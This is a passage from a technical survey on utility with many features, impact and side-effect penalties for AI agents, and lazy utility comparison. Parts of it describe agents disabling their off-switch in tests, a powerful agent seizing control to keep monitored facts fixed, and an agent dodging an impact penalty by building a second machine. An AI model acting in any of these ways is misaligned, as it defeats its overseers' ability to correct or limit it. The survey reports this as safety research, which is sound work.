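which is a function of x plus a function of y. For constant weights we need a further condition, that the hundredth unit of a feature is worth as much as the first.

Suppose instead that utility equals health times wealth, with health on a scale from 0 to 1. An action that only raises wealth from 20 to 30 is worth 8 to someone whose health is 0.8, but 4 to someone whose health is 0.4. The agent therefore needs to know its health to calculate the difference, even though the action doesn't change it. If all the options affect only wealth, health multiplies every difference by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. But suppose we add leisure to the utility, and the agent must choose between earning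 the extra 10 and taking a holiday worth 6. Then the healthier person should earn the money and the other should take the holiday.

A product can sometimes be turned into a sum by taking logarithms, since log(health × wealth) = log(health) + log(wealth). This preserves the ranking of certain outcomes but can change the ranking of uncertain ones. Suppose health is 0.5. A certain wealth of 10 gives a utility of 5, while an even chance of 4 or 18 gives an average utility of 5.5, so the gamble is better. If we average the logarithms instead, the gamble is only as good as a certain wealth of about 8.5, so the certain 10 is better. The average of a product also depends on how the features are correlated. If health is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and wealth 0 or 10, the average product is 5 if they are high together and 0 if one is high exactly when the other is low.

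### Ignoring small differences can make choices go in circles

An agent could also compare two options feature by feature, decide how much each gap matters, and add up the results. Amos Tversky studied this procedure in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In his additive difference model, an agent prefers x to y if

f₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + fₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0

Here uᵢ gives the value of each level of feature i, and fᵢ gives the importance of a difference in that value between the two options. Larger differences count for more, and swapping the options changes only the sign of fᵢ.

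Tversky worked out when such preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. With three or more features, preferences are transitive in general only if every fᵢ is linear, in which case the model reduces to a separate total for each option. With two features, f₁ and f₂ must be the same function apart from a change of scale. With one feature, preferences are always transitive.

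For example, suppose an agent compares two options by cubing the difference in each feature and adding the results. Among the options (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 4), the first beats the second, because 27 − 8 − 8 = 11. The second beats the third by the same amount, but the third beats the first, because −1 − 1 + 64 = 62.

A threshold has a similar effect. Let A = (0, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 0). The first feature has twice the weight of the second, but the agent ignores differences of 1 or less in it, perhaps because they seem too small to be worth calculating.

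| Comparison | First feature | Second feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | −1, ignored | +1 | A wins by 1 |
| B with C | −1, ignored | +1 | B wins by 1 |
| C with A | +2, counts as +4 | −2 | C wins by 2 |

If the agent ignored nothing, the totals would be 2, 3 and 4, and C would be best. With the threshold, an agent that holds C will pay a little each time to swap C for B, B for A, and then A for C, which leaves it holding C again with less money.

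*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) cites a general result by Yew-Kwang Ng. With a single feature and a threshold, the agent can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer C to A. With several features, the agent can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pirlot and Bouyssou later gave axioms for a wider family of models that also allow intransitive preferences but don't require the agent to add or subtract.

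People may choose this way too. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, from 2020, reports that a version of Tversky's model fits most of the individual data sets it examines, many of which contain circular patterns of choice. Critics reply that such patterns don't prove anyone's preferences are circular. If someone ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB equally often across trials, they will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three, although their ranking is never circular on any trial.

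Comparing every option with one fixed baseline removes the circle, because each option then gets a single score. The ranking can still be wrong. If B is the baseline in the example, A scores +1, B scores 0 and C scores −1, which is the reverse of the correct order.

Rounding the features before making any comparison is safer. If we round the first feature down to an even number, the totals become 2 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. This wrongly ranks A above B, but C, the best option, still comes first, and no total is off by more than 2. An agent that rounds this way is coarse-graining, because it treats futures with the same rounded features as equivalent.

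### A very long list of facts

Armstrong and Levinstein applied coarse-graining to a machine whose designers want it to do its job and change little else. They list millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two futures belong to the same cell if they agree on every fact. The impact of the machine is then

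impact = max over cells V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where "on" and "off" say whether the designers' signal to switch on the machine got through. The machine's utility is its score for the task minus a multiple of this impact.

The facts only define the cells, and the machine estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the facts. The designers must leave out facts too closely tied to whether the machine is switched on. For example, the machine's own electricity consumption would always reveal that it was on, but a whole country's consumption would not. Because impact is measured with probabilities, an action's unpredictable consequences don't count towards it. If the machine makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, the breakfast still counts as low impact because nobody could have predicted the result.

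The maximum is a poor measure when there are many cells. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 cells with the machine off, and into any of 1,000 different cells with it on. The formula gives an impact of only 0.001, although the two sets of futures share no cells. Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability would be 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that one could use softer versions of the maximum.

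A harder problem is that an agent could hold the listed facts fixed while it changes everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a long enough list makes this impractical, since the agent would have to satisfy every constraint at once. But they concede that an extremely powerful agent could take control of the world and set the facts to any values it wanted. They intend the list to catch the agent before it can do this.

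Making the list of features more physical doesn't help. Naiff and Goel describe a machine that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. They conclude that any measure of impact has to draw on what people value, which brings back the problem of latent variables.

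Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest using a large set of utility functions as the list and checking that switching on the machine hardly changes the expected value of any of them. Later researchers developed a related measure of how much an agent's actions change what it could still achieve.

### Which states can the agent still reach?

Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

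reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. If s is the present state and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s) = average of max(0, reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y))

The cruder measure from the sushi test is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one it can reach two, and after breaking both it can reach only one. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives a penalty of ½ for breaking one vase and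 ¾ for breaking both, while the cruder measure gives 1 in both cases.

By the same calculation, if every combination of intact and broken vases is a state, the relative reachability penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty is 0.999 for ten vases and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, so the robot has little reason to be careful after breaking the first few. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which could correct this.

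They tested the measure in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, where the robot can still move it. Neither path lets the robot restore the exact starting state. On the same 0 to 1 scale as in the sushi test, robots with no penalty or with the cruder measure scored 0. With relative reachability, the robot scored close to 1, whichever baseline they used. But the exact calculation compares all pairs of states, so they considered it impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

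### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect, with later rewards discounted, if it did a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

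penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent receives its task reward minus λ × penalty/scale. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, with values of 10 and 6 if the robot does nothing and 4 and 7 if it knocks over a vase. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 16. With the default λ of 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.71.

This penalty and relative reachability resemble Tversky's model because they apply a nonlinear function to each difference before adding the results. They don't produce circular preferences within one step, since the agent compares all its actions with the same baseline.

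Turner and colleagues argue that random rewards are useful, even though hardly any of them has anything to do with vases, because the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. For example, a robot that has wedged a crate in a corner is less able to achieve many different goals. In their experiments, five random rewards were enough.

They used five gridworlds in which the robot could trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. These were the results for robots that planned ahead with a perfect model, together with an ordinary learner that had no penalty:

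| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a robot that avoids being shut down can achieve more than one that is off. A penalty on losses alone would give it no reason to leave the off-switch alone. Relative reachability failed the vase test because its baseline let the robot gain by offsetting. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests if it uses their baseline and also penalizes gains.

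The off-switch test also shows how much a one-step comparison can understate an action's effect. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the robot stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with staying idle until the shutdown gives a penalty of about 250. A version that learned without a model made only the one-step comparison and failed this test.

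A heavy penalty can stop the robot from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the robot can't collect any auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals the scale, so the robot receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is greater than 1, this reward is negative and the robot never finishes.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Its levels have billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley, who created the game, thought that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds.

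In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and side effects were disturbances to green cells unrelated to the task. In an easy building task, the agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The figure was 63 per cent in a building task with more green cells and about 75 per cent in the removal task. When new cells appeared at random, it was 39 per cent, and the agent also earned 11 per cent more reward.

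A simple penalty for any change from the starting grid did better on side effects in the removal task and in the building task with more green cells. Little changed on its own in these tasks, so the starting grid was a good baseline. When new cells appeared at random, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. With a high enough λ, the agent using attainable utility preservation stopped moving.

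### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason for caring about reachability. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want the robot to put flowers in it. They imagine that an unknown task follows the present one, and that it consists of reaching some goal state i. If F(i) is the probability of that task and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the robot would need from state s, the robot receives extra reward in proportion to

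Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

This version gives the robot a reason to interfere with natural changes. Suppose a world moves by itself from state 0 to state 1 and can't go back, but the robot can prevent the move. Krakovna and colleagues show that preventing it earns more extra reward if F(0) is greater than (1 − γ) × F(1). With γ = 0.99, the robot allows the move only if tasks in state 1 are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in state 0.

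To prevent such interference, they add an imaginary second robot that starts from the baseline state s′. The real robot gets credit for a task only when both have finished it, so the exponent of γ becomes the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′). Suppose γ is 0.9, the second robot needs 2 steps, and the real one needs 4. The credit is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and relative reachability would impose a penalty of 0.9² − 0.9⁴ = 0.154. The credit and the penalty add up to 0.9² = 0.81, and their sum always depends only on the baseline. So in a world without chance, the two methods give the robot the same incentives.

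The experiments included the box, a vase in the robot's path, and two puzzles in which the robot had to collect two or three coins without getting the same number of boxes stuck. These are the average numbers of side effects per episode:

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
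| For future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to run |
| For future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the sushi restaurant, the network version interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The network made the larger puzzle feasible, but about a third of the boxes in it still got stuck.

### Whose options does the agent protect?

When *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) assessed the three methods, none had been tested outside simple simulations. The paper describes them as limited to environments such as gridworlds because they require states that the agent can observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the Q-values with any scores that a group of overseers can supply. Overman and Bayati tested this version on programming tasks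 and text-based games.

A more basic objection is that the methods measure only what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises this objection against both future tasks and attainable utility preservation. Suppose a robot locks a door to which it has the only key. Anyone on the other side is trapped, but the robot receives almost no penalty because it can still go anywhere with little delay.

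*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a case where protecting the surroundings conflicts with helping someone. The case is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent must reach a goal in a grid containing vats and can smash any vat next to it. The side-effect penalty is computed from random auxiliary rewards, as in attainable utility preservation.

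In the simplest grid, with nobody in the vat, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4 per cent to 99.5 per cent. When a person was in the vat, an agent with no penalty rescued them 99 per cent of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, the agent usually left the vat intact, so it rescued them only 0.3 per cent of the time.

Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimates from its own experience of being stuck in a vat. With both the penalty and this reward, the agent rescued the person more than 99 per cent of the time in all four grids that contained one. In the two most complicated of these grids, the penalty no longer did much to keep vats intact. The agent left 50 and 52 per cent of them intact with both terms, compared with 50 and 56 per cent with only the reward.

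Measuring only the agent's own abilities also leaves a loophole. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can sometimes escape such a penalty by building a second machine. If the penalty covers gained abilities, the agent can give the new abilities to the second machine and keep its own unchanged. It can therefore get around the penalty on gains that kept the robot from disabling its off-switch. Building a second machine doesn't help if the penalty covers only lost abilities, because the agent still loses them.

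## Can an agent choose well without computing total utility?

Even when an agent knows which features to forecast, forecasting them can take a lot of computation. An agent that cares about a thousand features would have to predict all of them for every option, even when ordering lunch. In a lazy comparison, the agent works out only the parts of two futures that differ. If its model and its utility meet certain conditions, it makes the same choice as an agent that calculates everything.

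### Two versions of the proposal

The two main informal statements of the idea are on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The earlier is in the comments under *Which drives can survive intelligence's self modification?* (Dmytry, 2012). Dmytry, a software developer, objects to the textbook picture in which an agent computes a number for each action and picks the action with the largest number. Each number is a sum over many possible futures, and evaluating even one future accurately can take almost unlimited time.

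Dmytry suggests growing two trees of predictions side by side, one for each action. The agent doesn't branch into anything identical in both trees, and adds up only the values that differ. It only needs to know whether the total difference is above or below zero, so it can sometimes stop early. Dmytry thinks people do much the same when they list the pros and cons of two choices next to each other.

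John Wentworth and David Lorell described the same shortcut in 2024 and called it lazy utility maximization. Their example is a diner choosing between lamb karahi and a sisig burrito for lunch. To calculate full expected utility, the diner would have to account for their father's old milk bottles and any tiny genetically engineered dragons that might exist in the future. But the diner expects these to be the same after either lunch, so the comparison can leave them out. The word "lazy" comes from programming, where languages such as Haskell compute a value only when another part of the program uses it.

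### The procedure, step by step

In a structural causal model, the children of a variable are the variables whose equations use it directly. To compare an option with a reference option, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. Change the action variable from the reference option to the other option, and leave all background causes as they are.
2. Recompute the children of the action.
3. If a child has the same value under both options, go no further along that path. If its value has changed, recompute its children too, always dealing with causes before their effects.
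4. When no changed variable has children left to check, find the terms of the utility that contain a changed variable.
5. Subtract each term's value under the reference option from its value under the other option, and add up the results.

If the agent is uncertain about the background causes, it does this for each state they might be in and averages the results, weighted by probability.

Suppose a diner has $200 in the bank and a utility that is the sum of 1,000 terms. The burrito, which is the reference option, costs $10, and the karahi costs $14.

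| Variable | Burrito | Karahi | Next step | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 6 | 9 | no children to check | +3 |
| Money left, at 0.25 per dollar | $190 | $186 | check the rent | −1 |
| Rent of $150 paid | yes | yes | stop | 0 |
| Afternoon alertness | 6 | 5 | check the report | −1 |
| Work report finished by five | yes | yes | stop | 0 |

The karahi is better by 1. Three terms have changed, and the agent has checked two more and found them unchanged. It hasn't looked at the other 995, whose sum could be 40 or 4 million without affecting the choice.

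The calculation takes slightly more work than the table suggests. To find out whether the diner can pay the rent, the agent has to know that morning's bank balance, even though lunch doesn't affect it. In general, the agent must look up every other cause of any variable it recomputes. If the balance were $160, the diner would have exactly $150 after the burrito but only $146 after the karahi. The rent would then go unpaid only if the diner chose the karahi, and the agent would have to follow the consequences.

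### What the shortcut assumes

The procedure needs a sparse model, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. If every variable depended on every other, the agent would have to recompute nearly all of them after any change. Sparsity also makes the model small enough to store. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations of values, but if each variable depends on at most two others, 80 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of every combination. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a model built like a computer program, in which small submodels call one another. A short program can represent an infinite causal diagram, and the agent expands only the part it needs.

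Even in a sparse model, a change can travel far along a long chain of single links. Wentworth and Lorell expect most changes to fall to zero quickly. They compare this with learning from observation, where you learn nothing about the price of petrol from seeing a bird fly past the office. If this conjecture about the world is wrong and changes spread widely, the procedure still gives the right answer but saves the agent less work.

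The utility must also be a sum of terms that each contain only a few variables. A term can be a product, such as health times wealth, as long as the agent looks up both factors when either one changes. The shortcut generally can't handle a utility that applies a curved function to the total. Suppose an agent dislikes risk in how good the whole world is, and maximises the average square root of the total. It must choose between a certain gain of 1 and a gamble with even odds of gaining 0 or 2.5. If everything else is worth 0, the certain gain scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.79. If everything else is worth 100, the certain gain scores 10.050 and the gamble scores 10.062, so the agent needs some idea of the total to choose correctly.

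Risk-averse agents with exponential utility, −exp(−cT), are an exception, where T is the total and c is a positive constant. If everything else is worth a fixed amount L, every option's score is multiplied by the same positive factor, exp(−cL), so L doesn't affect the ranking.

Finally, the two futures must share their background causes. An agent that stops whenever a variable has the same *probability* under both options can miss real effects. Suppose a flood has closed either the north road or the south road, with even odds. The karahi restaurant's courier checks the news and takes the open road, while the burrito restaurant's courier picks a road at random. Each courier has a one-half chance of taking the north road, so an agent that compares only this probability will stop there. But the karahi always arrives on time, while the burrito is late half the time. An agent that first fixes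 which road is closed and then compares the couriers' routes will see the difference.

### Can the agent store a difference and use it again?

A second commenter in the 2012 exchange objects that relative values are awkward to keep for later use. An agent that gives each action its own utility can record it and later compare it with the utility of any other action. If the agent knows only that the karahi beats the burrito by 1, that number seems useless for comparing either dish with soup.

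The agent can solve this by measuring every option against the same reference. Suppose the soup costs $4, gives an enjoyment of 5 and leaves the diner as alert as the burrito does. Compared with the burrito, it scores −1 for enjoyment and +1.50 for money, a total of +0.5. The karahi scored +1, so it beats the soup by 0.5, and the agent didn't have to compare them directly. Ten options require nine comparisons with the reference, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. For a single decision, the stored differences are as useful as total utilities, because both give each option one number on a common scale.

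Any fixed reference gives the correct ranking, but the agent has much less to calculate if the reference is an option that resembles the others. The burrito differs from the karahi in three terms that matter. A year in bed differs from both in hundreds of terms, and an agent that used it as the reference would have to calculate them all, only for them to cancel when it compares the two meals.

A stored difference also remains correct only while the facts behind it stay the same. The +1 for the karahi depended on the balance being well above the rent. The agent can list the variables it looked up and recheck the result if one changes. Hume (2019) similarly advises programmers never to recompute something from scratch if they can reuse or patch an old result. If the price of the karahi rises by $2, for example, the agent can subtract 0.5 from the karahi's score and leave everything else alone.

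The objection still partly applies across separate decisions. Like Jon at the landslide, the agent can't compare differences measured from different references unless it also works out how far apart the references are. Comparing total utilities would not require this step.

### Is it too early to optimise?

The second commenter's other complaint is that lazy comparison is a premature optimisation, which means making code faster but harder to read before knowing which part is slow. The commenter considers utility functions simple, and thinks a designer should write the straightforward version, profile it to see where the program spends its time, and only then decide what to improve. Even if people compare options by their differences, the commenter sees no reason to copy them, because the human mind is a cobbled-together mess and a poor model for design.

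Dmytry replies that a profiler can show which step is slow but not that a different method would avoid the step. Suppose a program removes duplicate entries from a file by comparing each entry with every other. For 10,000 entries, that takes about 50 million comparisons. A programmer using a profiler might try to speed up each comparison, but sorting the file first would be better, because it takes roughly 130,000 comparisons and puts duplicates next to each other.

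Another of Dmytry's examples is a programming contest in which entrants had ten seconds to render an image full of reflections. The organisers had made their reference image by firing simulated photons at random for about ten hours. The image's error shrank with the square root of the number of photons, so making it ten times smaller took a hundred times as many photons. The best entrants fired photons in organised patterns, which made the error shrink in proportion to the number of photons, and their ten-second images were more accurate than the reference. Dmytry adds that designers often can't put in a better method later, because the parts of the program have to exchange the right information from the start. For instance, a module that returns only a total utility doesn't show which terms changed.

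These examples show that waiting for a profiler can be a mistake. They don't show how much computation lazy comparison would save, since that depends on how much the options have in common. Dmytry also cites chess programs, which use many shortcuts. The second commenter answers that most of those shortcuts cut unpromising branches from the search, while the program still scores the remaining positions as usual. Dmytry responds that in chess the search is itself part of computing a move's utility, so cutting a branch means computing that utility less accurately.

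The second commenter also doubts that there is a problem to solve, arguing that organisms predict only their own future perceptions and happiness, so they don't simulate the universe. Dmytry answers that predicting perceptions requires simulating much of the surrounding world. The suggestion also leaves out anyone whose utility depends on latent variables, such as the health of children a donor will never meet.

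An experiment would settle more of this question than further argument. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal asked whether somebody could demonstrate it in a learning agent that plays a video game using a model of the game's world. No published experiment seems to have done so.

### Separate estimates can make the choice worse

Comparing options side by side can have benefits besides saving time. In the forum essay *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Alice and Bob must choose between two projects that reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much the first project reduces emissions and how much good each tonne of reduction does, then multiplies the two. Bob does the same for the second project. Both are well calibrated, and they choose the project with the higher result.

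Suppose the first project saves 110 tonnes and the second saves 100, and Alice and Bob both know this. A tonne is worth 10, but each of them independently estimates its value as 8 or 12, with equal probability. If Alice's estimate is 8 and Bob's is 12, Alice values the first project at 880 and Bob values the second at 1,200, so they choose the wrong one. This happens a quarter of the time. If they had compared the projects directly, they would have chosen the first without needing to know the value of a tonne.

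According to the essay, Alice and Bob could remove their inconsistency by agreeing on one value per tonne, but real estimates rarely share an identical step. For example, estimates for a health programme and a school programme may both depend on how a poor country will develop, but in different ways. To remove every inconsistency between the two estimates, a person might need to know all the logical consequences of their own beliefs.

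One person making both estimates can also go wrong, because people give different answers when they estimate the same thing twice. In the comments, a reader describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people the same trivia question again after two weeks. Averaging one person's two answers improved accuracy by a third as much as averaging the answers of two people. So part of the error in a person's guess changes from one occasion to the next.

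*Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* recommends making the two analyses as similar as possible. To compare two health programmes, we could ask how many more people one reaches and how much more it does for each person, without putting a value on health. This works well when the options produce the same kind of benefit. If one project saves more carbon but costs more money, Alice and Bob need the value of a tonne of carbon, though a shared estimate still prevents the error in the example.

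Unequal effort can also distort separate estimates. The series from the Pasadena game, 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, sums to about 0.69. Someone who stops after the first term is off by 0.31. Someone who then adds only the next three positive terms gets 1.68 and is off by 0.98, despite including more of the series. Similarly, a person who thinks of many advantages of one option and few of the other may do worse by thinking longer. Dmytry regards this as another reason to grow both trees together, so that the agent doesn't prune one more heavily than the other.

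### Caching what things are worth

In the lunch example, each dollar left over was worth 0.25. Hardly anyone values dollars for their own sake, so this number represents the value of the small things the diner will buy later in the month. The dollar's value is instrumental, which means it comes from what the money leads to. An agent could follow the extra $4 through every later purchase, but it is much quicker to work out the value of a dollar once and store it for reuse, which programmers call caching.

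The method goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who popularised dynamic programming, in which a planner computes the values of intermediate situations and reuses them. The stored values should satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)] }

V(s) is the stored value of situation s, r(s, a) is the agent's immediate gain from doing a in s, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a situation is the value of the best action the agent can take in it, counting both the immediate gain and the stored value of the next situation.

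Caching fits well with lazy comparison because it lets the agent stop early along a path. Once the agent has multiplied the $4 by 0.25, it doesn't need to trace the purchases, and doing so would count them twice. The 0.25 doesn't cover the rent, so the agent checked that separately.

A cached value can go out of date. Suppose the diner's employer cuts everyone's hours, so money is scarcer and each dollar is now worth 0.75 to the diner. The karahi's score should now be 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, which makes the burrito the better choice. An agent that still uses 0.25 will get +1 and order the karahi.

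If the agent updates some values and not others, its choices can also contradict one another. Suppose the diner has a voucher for $10 off the next lunch, and stored its value as 2.5 when a dollar was worth 0.25. The diner has since raised the value of a dollar to 0.75 without updating the voucher's value. When a colleague offers $4 for the voucher, the diner values the money at 3, more than the stored 2.5, and sells. Lunch the next day costs the diner $10 more than it would have with the voucher, for a net loss of $6.

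The agent can detect the mistake with the Bellman equation. The best use of the voucher is to save $10, which is worth 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, but the stored value is 2.5. The agent can find this out by looking only at the voucher and what it can get for it. Wentworth and Lorell note that repairing the mistake may take much more thought than detecting it, since correcting one value can make other stored values wrong. The same can happen with beliefs if an agent stores its conclusions and doesn't revisit them when the evidence changes.

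Passing the check doesn't prove that the values are right. A shop might exchange a red token for a blue one and a blue token for a red one, but never give anything else for either. If the agent has stored a value of 8 for each token and γ is 1, the values pass the check, although both tokens are worthless. With γ = 0.9, each token's value must be 0.9 times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero.

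One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal prefers the term "amortised" to "cached", because a learning system usually doesn't look up a stored number. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, trains a neural network on the results of its own searches. During a game, the network estimates how good a position is, and further search improves the estimate. The network has in effect compressed many earlier calculations into one fast step. Its estimates can go out of date, as cached values can, but the designers can't correct one wrong estimate on its own because the network doesn't store its values separately.

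## How far do the effects of an action spread?

Lazy comparison saves work only if most changes soon die out, as they did when the diner chose lunch. This depends on how strongly variables affect one another and how many others each one affects.

### A threshold for fading

Suppose an action changes one variable by 1 unit. Each affected variable passes on a fraction r of its change to b others, and no variable receives changes from two sources. At distance k there are bᵏ affected variables, each changed by rᵏ, so the total change at that distance is

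bᵏ × rᵏ = (rb)ᵏ

The total shrinks with distance if rb is below 1 and grows if rb is above 1:

| | r = 0.3, b = 2 | r = 0.6, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| rb | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Variables at distance 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Change in each of them | 0.000006 | 0.006 |
| Total change at distance 10 | 0.006 | 6.2 |
| Total change at distance 20 | 0.00004 | 38 |

With r = 0.6, the change in any single variable still shrinks with distance. An agent that checked one variable ten steps away would find a change of 0.006 and might stop there. But the 1,024 changes at that distance add up to six times the original change. Epidemics have the same threshold. If each infected person meets b others and infects each with probability r, the outbreak grows only if rb is above 1.

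If rb is below 1, the agent can also calculate how much it misses by stopping at distance k. The changes further out add up to (rb)ᵏ⁺¹/(1 − rb). Even when effects fade, the comparison can take a lot of computation, because the number of variables to look at depends on b. With r = 0.3 and b = 2, an agent that stops at distance 10 misses changes that add up to less than 1 per cent of the original one, but has to look at 2,047 variables. In a single chain with r = 0.6 and b = 1, it would miss the same amount after looking at only 11.

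Real variables rarely pass on a constant fraction of a change. The extra $4 for the karahi, for example, would have affected the rent only if the diner's bank balance had been low. The theorems that make the threshold precise are therefore stated in terms of the strongest influence that one variable can have on another.

### Dobrushin's condition

The mathematician Roland Dobrushin worked on models in physics where many particles influence their neighbours. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that changing variable j alone can alter the probabilities of variable i. It is 0 if j has no direct effect on i, and 1 if j can move i from one set of values to a completely different one. In the standard form given in *Boundary Free Energies in Disordered Ising Models* (2026), Dobrushin's condition is that for every variable i

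Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ α < 1

so that all the direct influences on any one variable add up to less than 1.

Dobrushin's comparison theorem then limits how far apart two models can be. Rebeschini and van Handel (2013), in *Comparison Theorems for Gibbs Measures*, present it in a form that we can apply to the futures with and without an action:

|difference in expected utility| ≤ Σᵢⱼ δᵢ × Dᵢⱼ × mⱼ

where D = I + C + C² + C³ + …

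Here mⱼ is how much the action directly changes the behaviour of variable j, and δᵢ is the most that variable i alone can change the utility. Dᵢⱼ adds up the influence of j on i along routes of every length, since Cⁿ accounts for routes with n links and the identity matrix I accounts for each variable's effect on itself.

For example, suppose each house in a long row influences each adjacent house with a strength of 0.3. The influences on any house add up to at most 0.6, so the condition holds. An action that directly changes one house can then alter the probabilities for a house k doors away by at most 0.6ᵏ/0.4. This limit is 0.015 at ten doors and 0.0001 at twenty, so an agent that cares about a particular house can ignore anything that happens far enough away.

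Dobrushin's condition limits the change in a single feature better than the total change across many. Rebeschini and van Handel also prove a version for models that run forward in time, where each variable depends only on the past and present. In the branching example with r = 0.6 and b = 2, every variable has one cause, with an influence of 0.6, so the condition holds. Yet the total change grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. The condition adds up the influences *on* each variable, which is enough if an agent cares about one distant person. If the agent cares about everybody, we have to add up the influence each variable has *on others*, which is 1.2 in this example.

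Effects may still fade in a model that fails Dobrushin's condition. Rebeschini and van Handel consider the classical theorem coarse, and extend it by measuring influence between blocks of variables instead of between single variables.

### Distant agents in a network

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study learning agents linked in a network, such as traffic signals on connected roads. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and on the present states of itself and its neighbours. Let Qᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect from a given starting point, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Now compare two starting points that differ only in the states and actions of agents more than k links from i. The network has the exponential decay property if, for every such pair,

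|Qᵢ − Qᵢ′| ≤ c × ρᵏ⁺¹

for some constant c and some ρ below 1.

Discounting alone guarantees this property, with ρ = γ. Influence travels one link per step, so nothing more than k links away can affect agent i's reward before step k + 1. By then the discount factor is γᵏ⁺¹. If no reward is larger than 1, the constant c is 1/(1 − γ).

However, the guarantee can be weak. With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can ever collect is 10, and agents more than 10 links away could still change that total by up to 3.1. This limit falls below 0.1 only at 43 links. If all agents in the network are within 10 links of each other, an agent can't use the guarantee to ignore anyone. The guarantee becomes much stronger if each agent's situation soon stops depending on where it started. If this dependence halves at every step, ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the limit at 10 links is about 0.0006.

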